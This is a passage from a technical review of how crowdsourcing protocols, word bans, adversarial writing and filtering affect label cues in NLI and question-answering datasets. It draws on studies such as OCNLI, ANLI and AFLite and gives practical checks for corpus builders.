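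It takes less work to talk to a few writers and pass on what they say to the rest. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project whose researchers could speak to some of their annotators but not to others. The first group had often reported problems before they appeared in the second group's work, so the researchers used those reports to improve the guidelines and video tutorials for everyone else. They observed that this can help but didn't measure by how much.

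### Where a banned cue can go

Banning a word under one label can turn it into a cue for the others. Suppose writers never use "not" in contradictions but use it equally often in entailments and neutral hypotheses. When "not" appears, a classifier can then rule out contradiction and guess correctly half the time instead of a third. By the last round, the linguists had banned "some" under both entailment and neutral, which was worse because, if everyone obeyed, any hypothesis containing it was a contradiction.

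Mixing the rounds weakens this effect. In the first round, "some" was a cue for entailment, and the later contradictions may partly balance that out. A test set drawn only from the last round would not be balanced in this way.

Writers can also replace the banned word with a substitute, as they did in the Chinese corpus that *OCNLI* describes. Its 145 writers were students at Chinese universities, majoring in Chinese or another language. They wrote about 56,000 hypotheses in four variants of MultiNLI's task. They wrote one hypothesis per label in the "single" variant and up to three per label in the others, on the theory that people start with the easiest idea and then have to think harder.

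The table gives the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in each variant, with their counts in contradictions and in all hypotheses. The last column shows the accuracy of a Chinese RoBERTa trained on a machine translation of MultiNLI.

| Variant | Added instruction | Strongest cues for contradiction | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | none | "any" (87 of 90), "no" (582 of 750) | 78.9% |
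| Multiple | none | "any" (97 of 103), "no" (721 of 912) | 77.3% |
| Encouraged | bonus for variety and for contradictions without negation | "any" (198 of 212), "ever" (131 of 137) | 71.3% |
| Constrained | at most one contradiction in three may contain a negation word; lower pay for violations | two words for "only" (179 of 216 and 207 of 280) | 70.8% |

Asking for more hypotheses didn't help with negation. Of the hypotheses with "no", 78% were contradictions in the single variant and 79% in the multiple one. The encouragement pushed "no" out of the top three cues, but "any" and "ever" often accompany a negation, so writers probably still relied on it. The firm limit removed negation from the list, but "only" took its place. Of the hypotheses with the more one-sided of the two words for "only", 83% were contradictions. Parrish and colleagues' linguists also eventually banned "only" in contradictions.

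Writers may have taken the substitute from the instructions, which illustrate contradiction with three sentences about a man who won a swimming competition. Two use negation, and the third uses "only" (the company "only" holds table tennis competitions). If the writers in the constrained variant saw the same samples, "only" was the one method they could still copy. The limit also applied just to contradictions, and the main cue for entailment was unaffected. "At least" occurred 110 times in the constrained variant, 105 of them in entailments.

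*OCNLI* has no hypothesis-only score for each variant, because all the single and multiple pairs went into the training set. The test set mixes the encouraged and constrained pairs. On this set, a RoBERTa trained on hypotheses from all four variants scored 65.0%, against a majority baseline of 38.1%. So even with the two stricter sets of instructions, the model could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

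The theory about thinking harder doesn't hold for cues either. The classifier correctly labeled 64.0% of the writers' first hypotheses, 65.6% of their second and 65.5% of their third. Anyone could use the public data to make the missing comparison between variants by training a separate classifier on the same number of pairs from each variant and testing it on that variant's remaining pairs.

The model trained on translated MultiNLI scored 8 points lower on the constrained pairs than on the single ones. Some of this drop is probably intended, since a model that learned from MultiNLI that negation means contradiction gets less help from pairs with little negation. The labels of the constrained pairs were also slightly more debatable, with all five votes the same for 57.6% of them and 62.1% of the single pairs. Parrish and colleagues matched the writers across variants, but *OCNLI* doesn't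 report doing this, so differences between the students could also have contributed.

Gururangan and colleagues point out that writers use many shortcuts, so even a ban without side effects would remove only some of the cues. The bans may help more by making writers think about each sentence than by removing the words, but no study has tested bans and challenges separately.

### Expert feedback compared with crowd feedback

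The guided groups received both rules and feedback, so for evidence about feedback we have to turn to question answering. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd writers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. One group only wrote questions. A second also had to explain the reasoning behind each answer. The other two groups took a tutorial and did three practice rounds with graded feedback, which came from experts in one group and mostly from other crowd writers in the other.

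The expert graders rated at least four questions per writer each round. They judged whether the question had a clear answer, how closely someone would have to read the passage, how creative the question was, and whether the wrong answers were tempting. Each writer who advanced received their scores, the average scores for comparison, and their best and worst questions. The rest dropped out, and only a fifth of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round.

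The researchers looked for artifacts by training RoBERTa to pick the right answer with part of the input missing. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| | No feedback | Explanations | Crowd feedback | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the question | 69.9% | 57.9% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| Accuracy without the passage | 41.9% | 38.3% | 43.9% | 42.8% |
| Accuracy from the answers alone | 34.9% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 35.7% |
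| People's lead over RoBERTa, in points | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| Cost per question | $1.75 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $3.76 |

People's lead over the model is measured on questions where every annotator agreed, so debatable answers can't explain it. By this measure, the questions written with expert feedback were the hardest for the model. A stronger model, UnifiedQA, trailed people by 6.7 points on these questions and by 1.4 points on those written with crowd feedback. The crowd graders were a poor substitute for experts because they often disagreed with each other, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.33, compared with 0.65 among the experts.

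The artifact results favour expert feedback less than they first seem to. In NLI terms, the passage is the premise, and the question and answer together form the hypothesis. The row without the passage is therefore closest to a hypothesis-only test, and expert feedback made no difference there. The large drop is in the row without the question. Writers without feedback often copied short answers from the passage, so a model could find the right answer by matching, much as an NLI model uses word overlap.

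Feedback seems to have improved what the graders rated. They scored how tempting the wrong answers were, and those answers became harder to eliminate. Length wasn't on their scoring sheet, and in all four groups the wrong answers still tended to be shorter than the right ones. A simple rule based on answer length got 34% of the expert-feedback questions right, almost as many as RoBERTa did when given only the answers.

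The experiment doesn't show whether the writers with expert feedback improved or the weaker ones just left. Either effect would be useful to a corpus builder, but losing writers gives the habits of each remaining one more influence. As in the NLI studies, the harder questions were not clearly better training data, though with about 1,500 questions per group, Nangia and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit.

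Most of the added cost of expert feedback comes from practice questions that don't end up in the corpus. The feedback raises the price to $4.23 per question, including the experts' time. Once trained, writers cost no more per question than untrained ones, so the training cost per question falls as they write more. Asking for explanations cost little but was ineffective. About half of a sample of 100 explanations were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of those were trivial.

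### What a team can copy

A team can run the same loop with ordinary tools, as long as it splits the writing into rounds of a few thousand pairs and leaves time between them for analysis. These are the checks worth running after each round:

| Check | Warning sign | Change for the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Count each word under each label | a common word leans towards one label | limit it under that label and pay for it under the others |
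| Train a hypothesis-only classifier on the latest round alone, then on all rounds | it beats the majority baseline by a growing margin | read the hypotheses it guesses most confidently and look for substitutes |
| Sort pairs by word overlap and count the labels in each bin | high overlap mostly means entailment | pay for entailments with new words, and for other hypotheses made of premise words |
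| Train a model on the pairs and test it on non-entailed HANS examples | it nearly always answers "entailment" | pay for hypotheses that reorder the premise |
| Have other people label a sample | they confirm fewer labels than before | explain or drop the challenge that causes the disputes |
| Compare the writers with one another | someone is unusually fast, copies a lot or repeats phrases | send feedback, then reduce that person's share of the work |

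Limiting a word is safer than banning it, because the word should be equally common under every label, and a ban makes it too rare under one. If 10% of the entailments and neutral hypotheses contain "not", about 10% of the contradictions should too. *OCNLI*'s limit of one negated contradiction in three comes closer to this than a ban does, but the right limit depends on how often the word occurs under the other labels.

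Challenges about word overlap should specify which label they apply to. Parrish and colleagues let writers attempt a challenge under any label. Using only the premise's content words is easiest in an entailment, so that challenge could strengthen the association between overlap and entailment that it is meant to weaken. However, they also offered a higher bonus for entailments that used none of the premise's content words, which works against this association.

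In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 crowd writers produce 1,225 reading comprehension questions and recorded how long each person took, what they typed, how much they copied from the passage and how often they reused a phrasing. Models that saw only part of the input did better on questions by people who took more shortcuts, and models trained on those people's questions generalised worse. Hardly anyone avoided shortcuts, so a team should look for writers who take unusually many. The recorded measures need no labels or trained model, so a team can use them to check individual writers within hours of the first submissions.

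In *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (2023), an analyst reviews every example as it comes in, and the writer sees its quality scores and their own rank. This catches problems earlier but takes expert time for every example. *SEA-NLI* used GPT-5.2 instead of an expert, rewriting hypotheses over several steps to remove words typical of one label and to even out the overlap. The sentences also got longer at every step, so a team that automates its revisions should check after each step that length hasn't become a cue to the label.

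Whatever the team measures every week will improve, because the writers get instructions meant to improve it. The team should therefore hold back at least one test until the end, as Parrish and colleagues did with ANLI. It should also have a small group write from the same premises without guidance. Otherwise it can't tell whether a drop in the hypothesis-only score comes from the new rules or from an easier batch of texts.

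## Changing what writers are asked to do

In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, the writers guided by linguists still did MultiNLI's basic task, filling three empty boxes for each premise. Bowman and colleagues changed the task itself in their 2020 comparison of five writing protocols. They hired 19 professional annotators in the United States, and about ten worked on each protocol. Each protocol produced 8,500 training examples and at least 300 validation examples, all with premises from English Wikipedia.

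### Five interfaces

The examples below come from a random, unfiltered sample, with the premises shortened here.

| Protocol | What the annotator did | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes | wrote one new sentence for each label | A board was concerned about the amount of cash kept by its company's Libyan office | The board thinks the office should hold more cash | contradiction |
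| Paragraph | did the same for a whole paragraph | A newspaper was sold twice, got a new editor in February 2009 and closed that July | The editor took over in March 2019 | contradiction |
| Edited premise | changed three copies of the premise to fit the three labels | A standpoint is believed to promote Deaf people's right to collective space | The standpoint is believed to demote that right | contradiction |
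| Edited similar sentence | did the same with three copies of another, similar sentence | A woman is a professor of immunology and related subjects at an institute in Mumbai | She is also professor of mathematics there | neutral |
| Contrast | wrote sentences that fit the premise but not a second, similar one | A Swedish dancer was active in the United States from 1978 | He was a dancer in America in the 1970s | entailment |

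Two of the protocols need a sentence similar to the premise. A program found each one by searching Wikipedia for sentences close in meaning, keeping those with the same subject, and choosing the one that shared the most words and names with the premise.

In the contrast protocol, annotators saw a premise and a second sentence, and wrote one hypothesis that was true only of the premise and another that was false only of the premise. If the second sentence were about a dancer who never left Sweden, "He was a dancer in America in the 1970s" could be the true hypothesis, but "He was a dancer" could not, because it is true of both sentences. Bowman and colleagues found no intuitive way to ask for neutral hypotheses under this protocol, so its data have only two labels.

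Pre-filling the text boxes was meant to save writers typing and to keep the three hypotheses so similar that little besides their labels would differ. Other researchers pursue that similarity by editing finished premise-hypothesis pairs until the label changes.

### Effect on the cues

The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa after training on each three-label dataset. Guessing gets about 33%.

| | Empty boxes | Paragraph | Edited premise | Edited similar sentence |
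|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only, tested on the same protocol | 57.9% | 48.3% | 40.4% | 45.1% |
| Hypothesis only, tested on MultiNLI | 52.2% | 47.0% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| Both texts, tested on the same protocol | 84.8% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Both texts, tested on MultiNLI | 81.5% | 78.2% | 79.8% | 82.6% |

All three changes weakened the cues, and editing the premise weakened them most. If the validation sets had only about 300 examples, each same-protocol score has a margin of error of five or six points. The drop from 57.9% to 40.4% is much too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the three altered protocols is uncertain.

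The classifier trained on edited similar sentences did better on MultiNLI's hypotheses than on those from its own protocol. The annotators must have kept some of the usual habits in a weaker form. A classifier can learn to guess a label from a word that is only weakly associated with it, and the guess is right more often in MultiNLI, where the association is stronger.

The contrast data have only two labels, so guessing gets about 50% and they need a separate comparison. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 56.9% on them, compared with 62.4% on an equal-sized sample of MultiNLI with two labels. The contrast protocol therefore seems to reduce cues too, but "only", "never" and "no" were still the strongest cues in its data. For example, 102 of the 135 hypotheses with "no" were contradictions.

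### Why editing weakens the negation cue

When annotators started with empty boxes, they used "never" in 255 hypotheses, 231 of which were contradictions. When they edited a copy of the premise instead, no negation word was among the four strongest cues. This is probably because someone with an empty box has to write a whole sentence, and denying the premise is an easy way to do it, while someone editing the premise can contradict it by changing one word, such as "promote" to "demote". Copying probably also spreads negation across the labels, since a "not" in the premise starts out in all three boxes and will often stay in the entailment and neutral hypotheses.

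Editing also introduced some weaker cues. "Eight" and "refused" each appeared in 15 hypotheses, 13 of them contradictions, perhaps because changing a number or a verb is an easy edit. "Years" appeared in 239 hypotheses, 135 of them neutral. Its z-score on Gardner and colleagues' significance test is about 8, compared with 19 for "never" in the empty-box data.

Edited pairs also need an overlap test. Bowman and colleagues didn't train an overlap-only classifier, but they report the average length of the hypotheses and the average number of words missing from the premise. Dividing the second by the first gives an approximate new-token rate:

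| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes | 22% | 43% | 39% |
| Paragraph | 18% | 32% | 26% |
| Edited premise | 17% | 25% | 22% |

Editing the premise narrows the differences between labels here as well. Starting from a similar sentence apparently doesn't, since the rate is 25% for entailments and 48% for neutral hypotheses. Editing the premise also brought back a small difference in length. Neutral hypotheses averaged 17 tokens and the others about 15, probably because annotators added a detail to an already complete sentence.

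### Writer or task

The empty-box results help separate the writer's influence from the task's. The annotators were professionals who received regular feedback, including warnings against patterns such as making entailments shorter than contradictions. The feedback seems to have worked for length, since hypotheses averaged between 10.2 and 10.6 tokens under every label. Yet the hypothesis-only score was 57.9%, about the same as the 56.8% for an equal-sized sample of MultiNLI, which crowd writers wrote.

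This suggests that carelessness isn't the main cause of the cues, but the comparison is imperfect. MultiNLI's sample covers several genres, which makes cues harder to learn. A sample from its government documents alone gave 63.7%, so when both samples come from a single source, the professionals' examples have somewhat weaker cues. Only about ten people wrote the empty-box data, so a classifier could learn their personal habits. Using "never" may be one such habit, since the word occurs almost three times as often as in the MultiNLI sample, while "no" occurs only a quarter as often.

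Stronger evidence comes from comparing the same professionals across protocols. Many of them worked under several, and a new interface lowered the hypothesis-only score by 10 to 17 points. Annotators did the protocols one after another, so they had received more feedback before the later ones, which could explain a little of the drop. But feedback without a change of task had left the score at 57.9%, so most of the drop probably comes from the new task.

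### The cost in training

Bowman and colleagues mainly wanted better data for intermediate training, but the alternatives did not provide it. They trained RoBERTa and XLNet, a language model with a different design, on each dataset and then on the eight SuperGLUE tasks. The table gives the published averages, followed by averages that exclude the three tasks with very little data.

| Intermediate training | RoBERTa, all tasks | XLNet, all tasks | RoBERTa, five tasks | XLNet, five tasks |
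|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 62.7 | 75.3 | 69.0 |
| Empty boxes | 72.2 | 67.7 | 76.4 | 73.0 |
| Paragraph | 70.3 | 67.3 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| Edited premise | 69.6 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 73.3 |
| Edited similar sentence | 70.3 | 67.2 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Contrast | 69.2 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 73.2 |
| MultiNLI sample of the same size | 71.0 | 67.6 | 76.8 | 73.4 |

(The published averages match the individual task scores only if one divides their sum by nine instead of eight. They are therefore too low to compare with SuperGLUE scores from other papers, though the ranking is unaffected.)

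Of the five protocols, the empty-box one gave the highest average score for both models. With RoBERTa, its data raised the average by 4.9 points, and the alternatives raised it by 1.9 to 3.0 points less. Bowman and colleagues call this result conclusively negative because the scores varied little when they repeated the training.

It is safe to conclude that none of the alternatives produced better training data than the empty box, but it is less certain that they produced worse data. As in Parrish and colleagues' experiment, there is only one dataset per protocol, and other annotators might have produced different results. Much of the empty-box data's lead also comes from the three tasks with little data. In one of them, in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, RoBERTa scored 76.9% after training on the empty-box data and 65.4% to 68.3% after training on the alternatives,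 but few of the models in the study beat chance on this task. On the other five tasks, the lead shrinks to between 0.4 and 1.4 points for RoBERTa and disappears for XLNet.

The alternatives didn't save time either. Annotators took three to four minutes per premise under every protocol, so editing was no faster than writing from scratch, and reading a paragraph wasn't noticeably slower than reading a sentence. The contrast protocol was the least efficient because it yielded two pairs per premise instead of three, and annotators skipped about 10% of the prompts.

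### Why cleaner data might train models less well

Bowman and colleagues think that an open-ended task encourages a kind of creativity that is useful for training, and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect. But they didn't measure creativity, and there are other explanations.

One possible explanation is label noise. Nobody relabelled the examples, and a small edit can easily produce a pair whose label is debatable. Models trained on the three altered three-label datasets did worse than the empty-box model on GLUE's diagnostic set, which would be consistent with noisier labels. But the model trained on edited similar sentences scored slightly higher on MultiNLI than the empty-box model, so the labels in its training data can't be much noisier.

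Variety may matter too. A hypothesis that keeps most of the premise's wording adds little new language, so a model may learn less from 8,500 edited hypotheses than from 8,500 written from scratch. This doesn't apply to the paragraph protocol, whose annotators started with empty boxes. Models trained under that protocol may have missed part of the evidence, because the researchers cut off each input at 128 word pieces and the average paragraph alone had 67 words. The contrast data are also at a disadvantage because they lack neutral pairs.

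The alternatives may therefore have fallen short for different reasons. Relabelling a few hundred pairs from each dataset would at least show how much of the problem is label noise. For someone building a test, the training results matter little, and editing the premise looks like the best of these protocols if people check the labels.

### Writing to fool a model

Other researchers have kept the empty box but changed the goal. (Some have dropped the writing altogether and let a program pair up existing sentences, as in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020).) In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ANLI, crowd writers had to find hypotheses that a model would label incorrectly:

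1. The writer sees a short passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit.
2. A model labels the pair, and the writer sees how likely it considers each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If the model is wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed. Two other people then label the pair, and a third decides if they disagree. The writer earns a bonus if they confirm the label.
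4. Confirmed errors go into the training, development and test sets. Hypotheses that the model labelled correctly go only into the training set, without a check.
5. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and start the next round with new passages.

In one pair from the third round, the premise is that a motorcyclist hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. People labelled the pair "entailment", but the model predicted "neutral".

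| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | also fact-checking data and round 1 | also round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides, RTE |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
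| Other people confirmed the error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mean seconds per confirmed error | 199 | 355 | 284 |

In rounds 2 and 3, writers faced at each turn a RoBERTa model chosen at random from a group, so that they couldn't exploit a single model's quirks.

The two rows about errors show why step 3 is essential. In the last two rounds, other people confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors. If the writer's label is wrong, a correct prediction is counted as an error, so a test built from unchecked errors would contain a large share of bad labels. After the check, ANLI's labels were about as reliable as SNLI's. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.67 to 0.74 across the three test sets, compared with 0.70 for SNLI, and a linguist considered only 3% to 4% of the development pairs ambiguous or debatable.

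### Cues in ANLI

Asking writers to fool a model should discourage the usual shortcuts. BERT had learned from SNLI and MultiNLI to associate "never" with contradiction, so a writer who used the word to create a contradiction would usually fail to fool it and have to try something else.

The hypothesis-only results fit this explanation. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses from different sources:

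| Hypothesis-only training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% | 62.0% |
| ANLI | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% | 51.9% |

Cues from SNLI and MultiNLI were useless on ANLI, where guessing is right 33% of the time. But a classifier trained on ANLI's own hypotheses beat guessing by 18 points in round 1 and by 8 to 9 points in the later rounds. Nie and colleagues say such models perform only slightly above chance, which understates the first-round result. The writers had abandoned the habits that BERT had learned and developed others. For example, 38% of sampled pairs in round 1 depended on numbers, including dates and ages, as did 32% in round 2 and 10% in round 3. The score may have fallen after round 1 because the next round's model had learned the new habits too, so writers could no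 longer rely on them.

Bowman and colleagues trained a classifier on 8,500 examples drawn from SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI combined, and it scored 34.3% on ANLI. Only about 15% of the combined data comes from ANLI, or about 1,250 of the 8,500 examples, so the classifier had mainly learned SNLI's and MultiNLI's cues. It scored 54.4% on MultiNLI. Its failure on ANLI doesn't show that ANLI lacks cues of its own, and is the same kind of evidence as the row for SNLI and MultiNLI above.

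For the same reason, their transfer results are weak evidence about model-fooling data. RoBERTa averaged slightly lower on SuperGLUE after training on the combined sample (70.5) than on the MultiNLI sample (71.0), but half of the combined sample came from SNLI, which is based on photo captions.

Nie and colleagues tested ANLI as training data more directly by replacing part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with it while keeping the total size the same. RoBERTa improved greatly on ANLI itself, but its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most half a point. Adding ANLI to the other data raised accuracy from 62% to 81% on a set of problems in numerical reasoning, which ANLI's writers often tested. Accuracy stayed about the same on sets that use negation or word overlap to mislead models, so adding ANLI did not stop RoBERTa from relying on its best-known shortcuts.

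### Twenty rounds instead of three

Three rounds may be too few, since the model changes only twice. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), crowd writers worked for 20 rounds. To make this affordable, the researchers used only ten premises, all paragraphs from old books, and two labels, entailment and non-entailment. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, and other workers checked the labels.

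The researchers and five colleagues then wrote about 1,000 test hypotheses for the same paragraphs, without a model. Over the first four rounds, the ordinary data were the best for training. After 20 rounds, the data collected with the updated model were clearly better. RoBERTa trained on them scored 84.4%, making 26% fewer errors than when trained on the ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The data collected with the unchanging model were of intermediate value.

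Examples written against the updated model cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because accuracy soon levelled off as more ordinary data was added.

Their results on cues need an adjustment, because the three groups wrote different shares of entailments:

| | No model | Unchanging model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that are not entailments | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
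| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Lead over always answering "non-entailment", in points | 16.9 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Entailments among pairs with over 90% overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Excess over the share of entailments in all pairs, in points | 12.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

Writing against the updated model lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by almost six points, but its lead over the majority baseline fell by less than two. The link between overlap and entailment, however, nearly disappeared.

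The high hypothesis-only scores could arise without strong cues from the writers, because with hundreds of hypotheses about each paragraph, a classifier can learn a paragraph's content without seeing it. If several entailed hypotheses mention that Michael Faraday's father was a blacksmith, the classifier can use this fact to label another hypothesis. This would be much harder in a corpus with many premises and few hypotheses for each.

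The small number of premises also limits what can be concluded from the training result, since the training and test hypotheses were about the same ten paragraphs. Training on any of the three datasets gave about the same accuracy on HANS and the mismatched half of MultiNLI, no better than before the extra training. In question answering, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions with or without a model to fool (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, 2021). Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other tests written that way, but worse on a varied collection of out-of-domain tests. The evidence so far supports using this method to cover a fixed body of text thoroughly, but not to improve out-of-domain accuracy.

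### Whether the data fit one model's weaknesses

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to tests built from examples that fooled a particular model, partly because researchers could top the ranking with a model that makes different mistakes rather than fewer. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of ordinary pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test consisting only of pairs that fooled the first model, that model scores 0% and the other about 90%, although neither is better at the task. Such a test may also omit whatever the fooled model already does well, so it can't show that a new model has become worse at those things.

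ANLI shows signs of the problem. After training on all the data, RoBERTa beat XLNet by about six points in round 1, where writers tried to fool BERT. In rounds 2 and 3, where they tried to fool RoBERTa, XLNet led by two and four points. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested a wide range of models trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI. In rounds 2 and 3, most scored near chance, while the large RoBERTa model scored well below it. The researchers stress that two fooled models are too few for a firm conclusion.

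A recent result points the same way. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the text of NLI pairs as a baseline for their own method. The gaps they report imply that it scored at least 57% in round 2 and 54% in round 3, well above RoBERTa's 48.9% and 44.4%. In round 1, the only round where RoBERTa wasn't the target, it scored at most about 72%, slightly below RoBERTa's 73.8%. Better pretraining could explain why a newer model scores higher, but not why it has no advantage in round 1.

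Still, the effect is only partial. The pairs that fooled RoBERTa were hard for nearly every model that Phang and colleagues tested in 2021. ALBERT, a relative of BERT that played no part in collecting the training data, scored 83.1% on Wallace and colleagues' expert-written test after training on the ordinary data and 85.8% after training on the data from the updated model. That gain is about half of RoBERTa's, so the benefit seems to be partly specific to the fooled model and partly general.

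Tests written to fool models also become easier as models improve. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) found that FM2, a collection of claims written to fool opponents in a game, had become easier for models than for people. ANLI has remained more difficult, at least for small and mid-sized models. In *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026), the best of six open models, Gemma 3 27B, reached an F1 of 67% on round 3 with 24 worked examples in the prompt. That comparison didn't include the strongest current models.

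A builder who wants a difficult test can reduce the bias by having writers try to fool models from several families, and by including a set of pairs written without any model. The documentation should name the models that writers had to fool. Scores for those models and their close relatives are unfairly low, so they shouldn't be used to measure the test's difficulty.

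## Rewriting or filtering a finished corpus

The builder of a corpus full of cues can delete or edit pairs instead of collecting new ones. Deletion takes less work, but like a ban on a word under one label, it can turn one cue into another. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every contradiction that contains "no". In the sample of 8,500 MultiNLI pairs that Bowman and colleagues analysed, this would delete 407 pairs and leave 54 that contain "no", none of them contradictions, so the word would become a cue for entailment or neutral.

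Gururangan and colleagues would rather balance the word across the labels, but doing that by deletion is wasteful. If half of the 54 other pairs are entailments and half are neutral, the builder can keep only 27 contradictions with "no" and has to delete 380. Each deletion also changes the balance of every other word in the pair. Filtering could effectively remove "nobody" from SNLI, as Gardner and colleagues point out, because the word hardly ever occurs there outside contradictions. It could also remove useful inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal".

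### Filtering with a classifier

AFLite, the algorithm that Herlihy and Rudinger used to split MedNLI, can also delete the pairs that simple classifiers label most reliably. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the algorithm along with a test of commonsense reasoning, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied it to SNLI in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). Their simple classifiers used a larger model's numerical representations of both sentences, so they could also find cues that depend on the premise.

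The table shows the results for representations from three different models. The researchers filtered both the training and development data. The last column shows how often individual annotators agreed with the official label.

| Model behind the filter | Training pairs left | RoBERTa, both texts | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 550,000 | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
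| ESIM | 138,000 | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 pairs. But even the strictest filter left hypothesis-only accuracy about 15 points above the one-third expected by chance. The filter also nearly doubled the share of individual votes that disagree with the official label, from 12% to 22%, so debatable pairs make up more of the filtered test set.

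Replacing ESIM with RoBERTa in the filter lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by only 5 more points, but it lowered accuracy with both premise and hypothesis by 16 more. The stronger filter may have removed pairs with cues that involve both sentences, or pairs that pretrained models can solve without such cues. AFLite can't distinguish the two, because it only checks whether a pair is easy to label. A low score on a filtered test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't make inferences.

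The results for training are more encouraging. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 pairs left by a milder filter and tested it on the non-entailed half of HANS. The model scored 94% on lexical overlap, 46% on subsequences and 39% on constituents, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% after training on all of SNLI. Training on a random 182,000 pairs gave much lower scores than either. Without results for the entailed half, it is unclear whether some of the gain comes from the model predicting "entailment" less often. On GLUE's diagnostic set and a collection of stress tests, the model trained on filtered data did about as well as the one trained on the full corpus.

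Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that neither filtering nor adding examples can remove every cue without also removing what a model should learn. Suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word occurs once under each label, but a model can still memorise the two-word phrases. A model that does so will label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". The builder could balance two-word phrases next, then longer combinations. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the labels no longer depend on the text, so a model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a good stopping point between balancing single words and balancing every combination.

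They also object that balancing can remove sensible default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. This matters for NLI because its labels depend on what a reasonable person would infer. They oppose trying to remove every correlation, but accept that balancing can reduce some and improve generalisation.

### Editing a pair until its label changes

Instead of deleting pairs, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit them. Bowman and colleagues' annotators had edited copies of the premise to create new hypotheses. Here both sentences already existed, and each worker changed only one of them:

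1. The researchers drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI, with balanced labels.
2. In one task, workers kept the premise and revised the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. In another, they kept the hypothesis and revised the premise. The new text had to fit its label, make sense, and contain no unnecessary changes.
3. Three other workers checked each revised pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements.
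4. The researchers kept an original pair only if all four of its revisions were valid, which meant discarding about 9% of the data.

This left 2,266 originals and 9,064 revisions, according to *PairCFR* (2024), a later paper on training with such data. The training set has 1,666 originals, 3,332 pairs with a revised premise and 3,332 with a revised hypothesis.

For a premise that places some students in a lecture hall, a worker changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which changed the label from entailment to contradiction. For the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd", a worker instead edited the premise, changing "woman" to "person", which made the hypothesis neutral.

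### Why the two kinds of edit differ

In the first corpus that Feng and colleagues built, each original pair has two edited versions that change only the premise. The three pairs share a hypothesis but have different labels, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets exactly one of them right.

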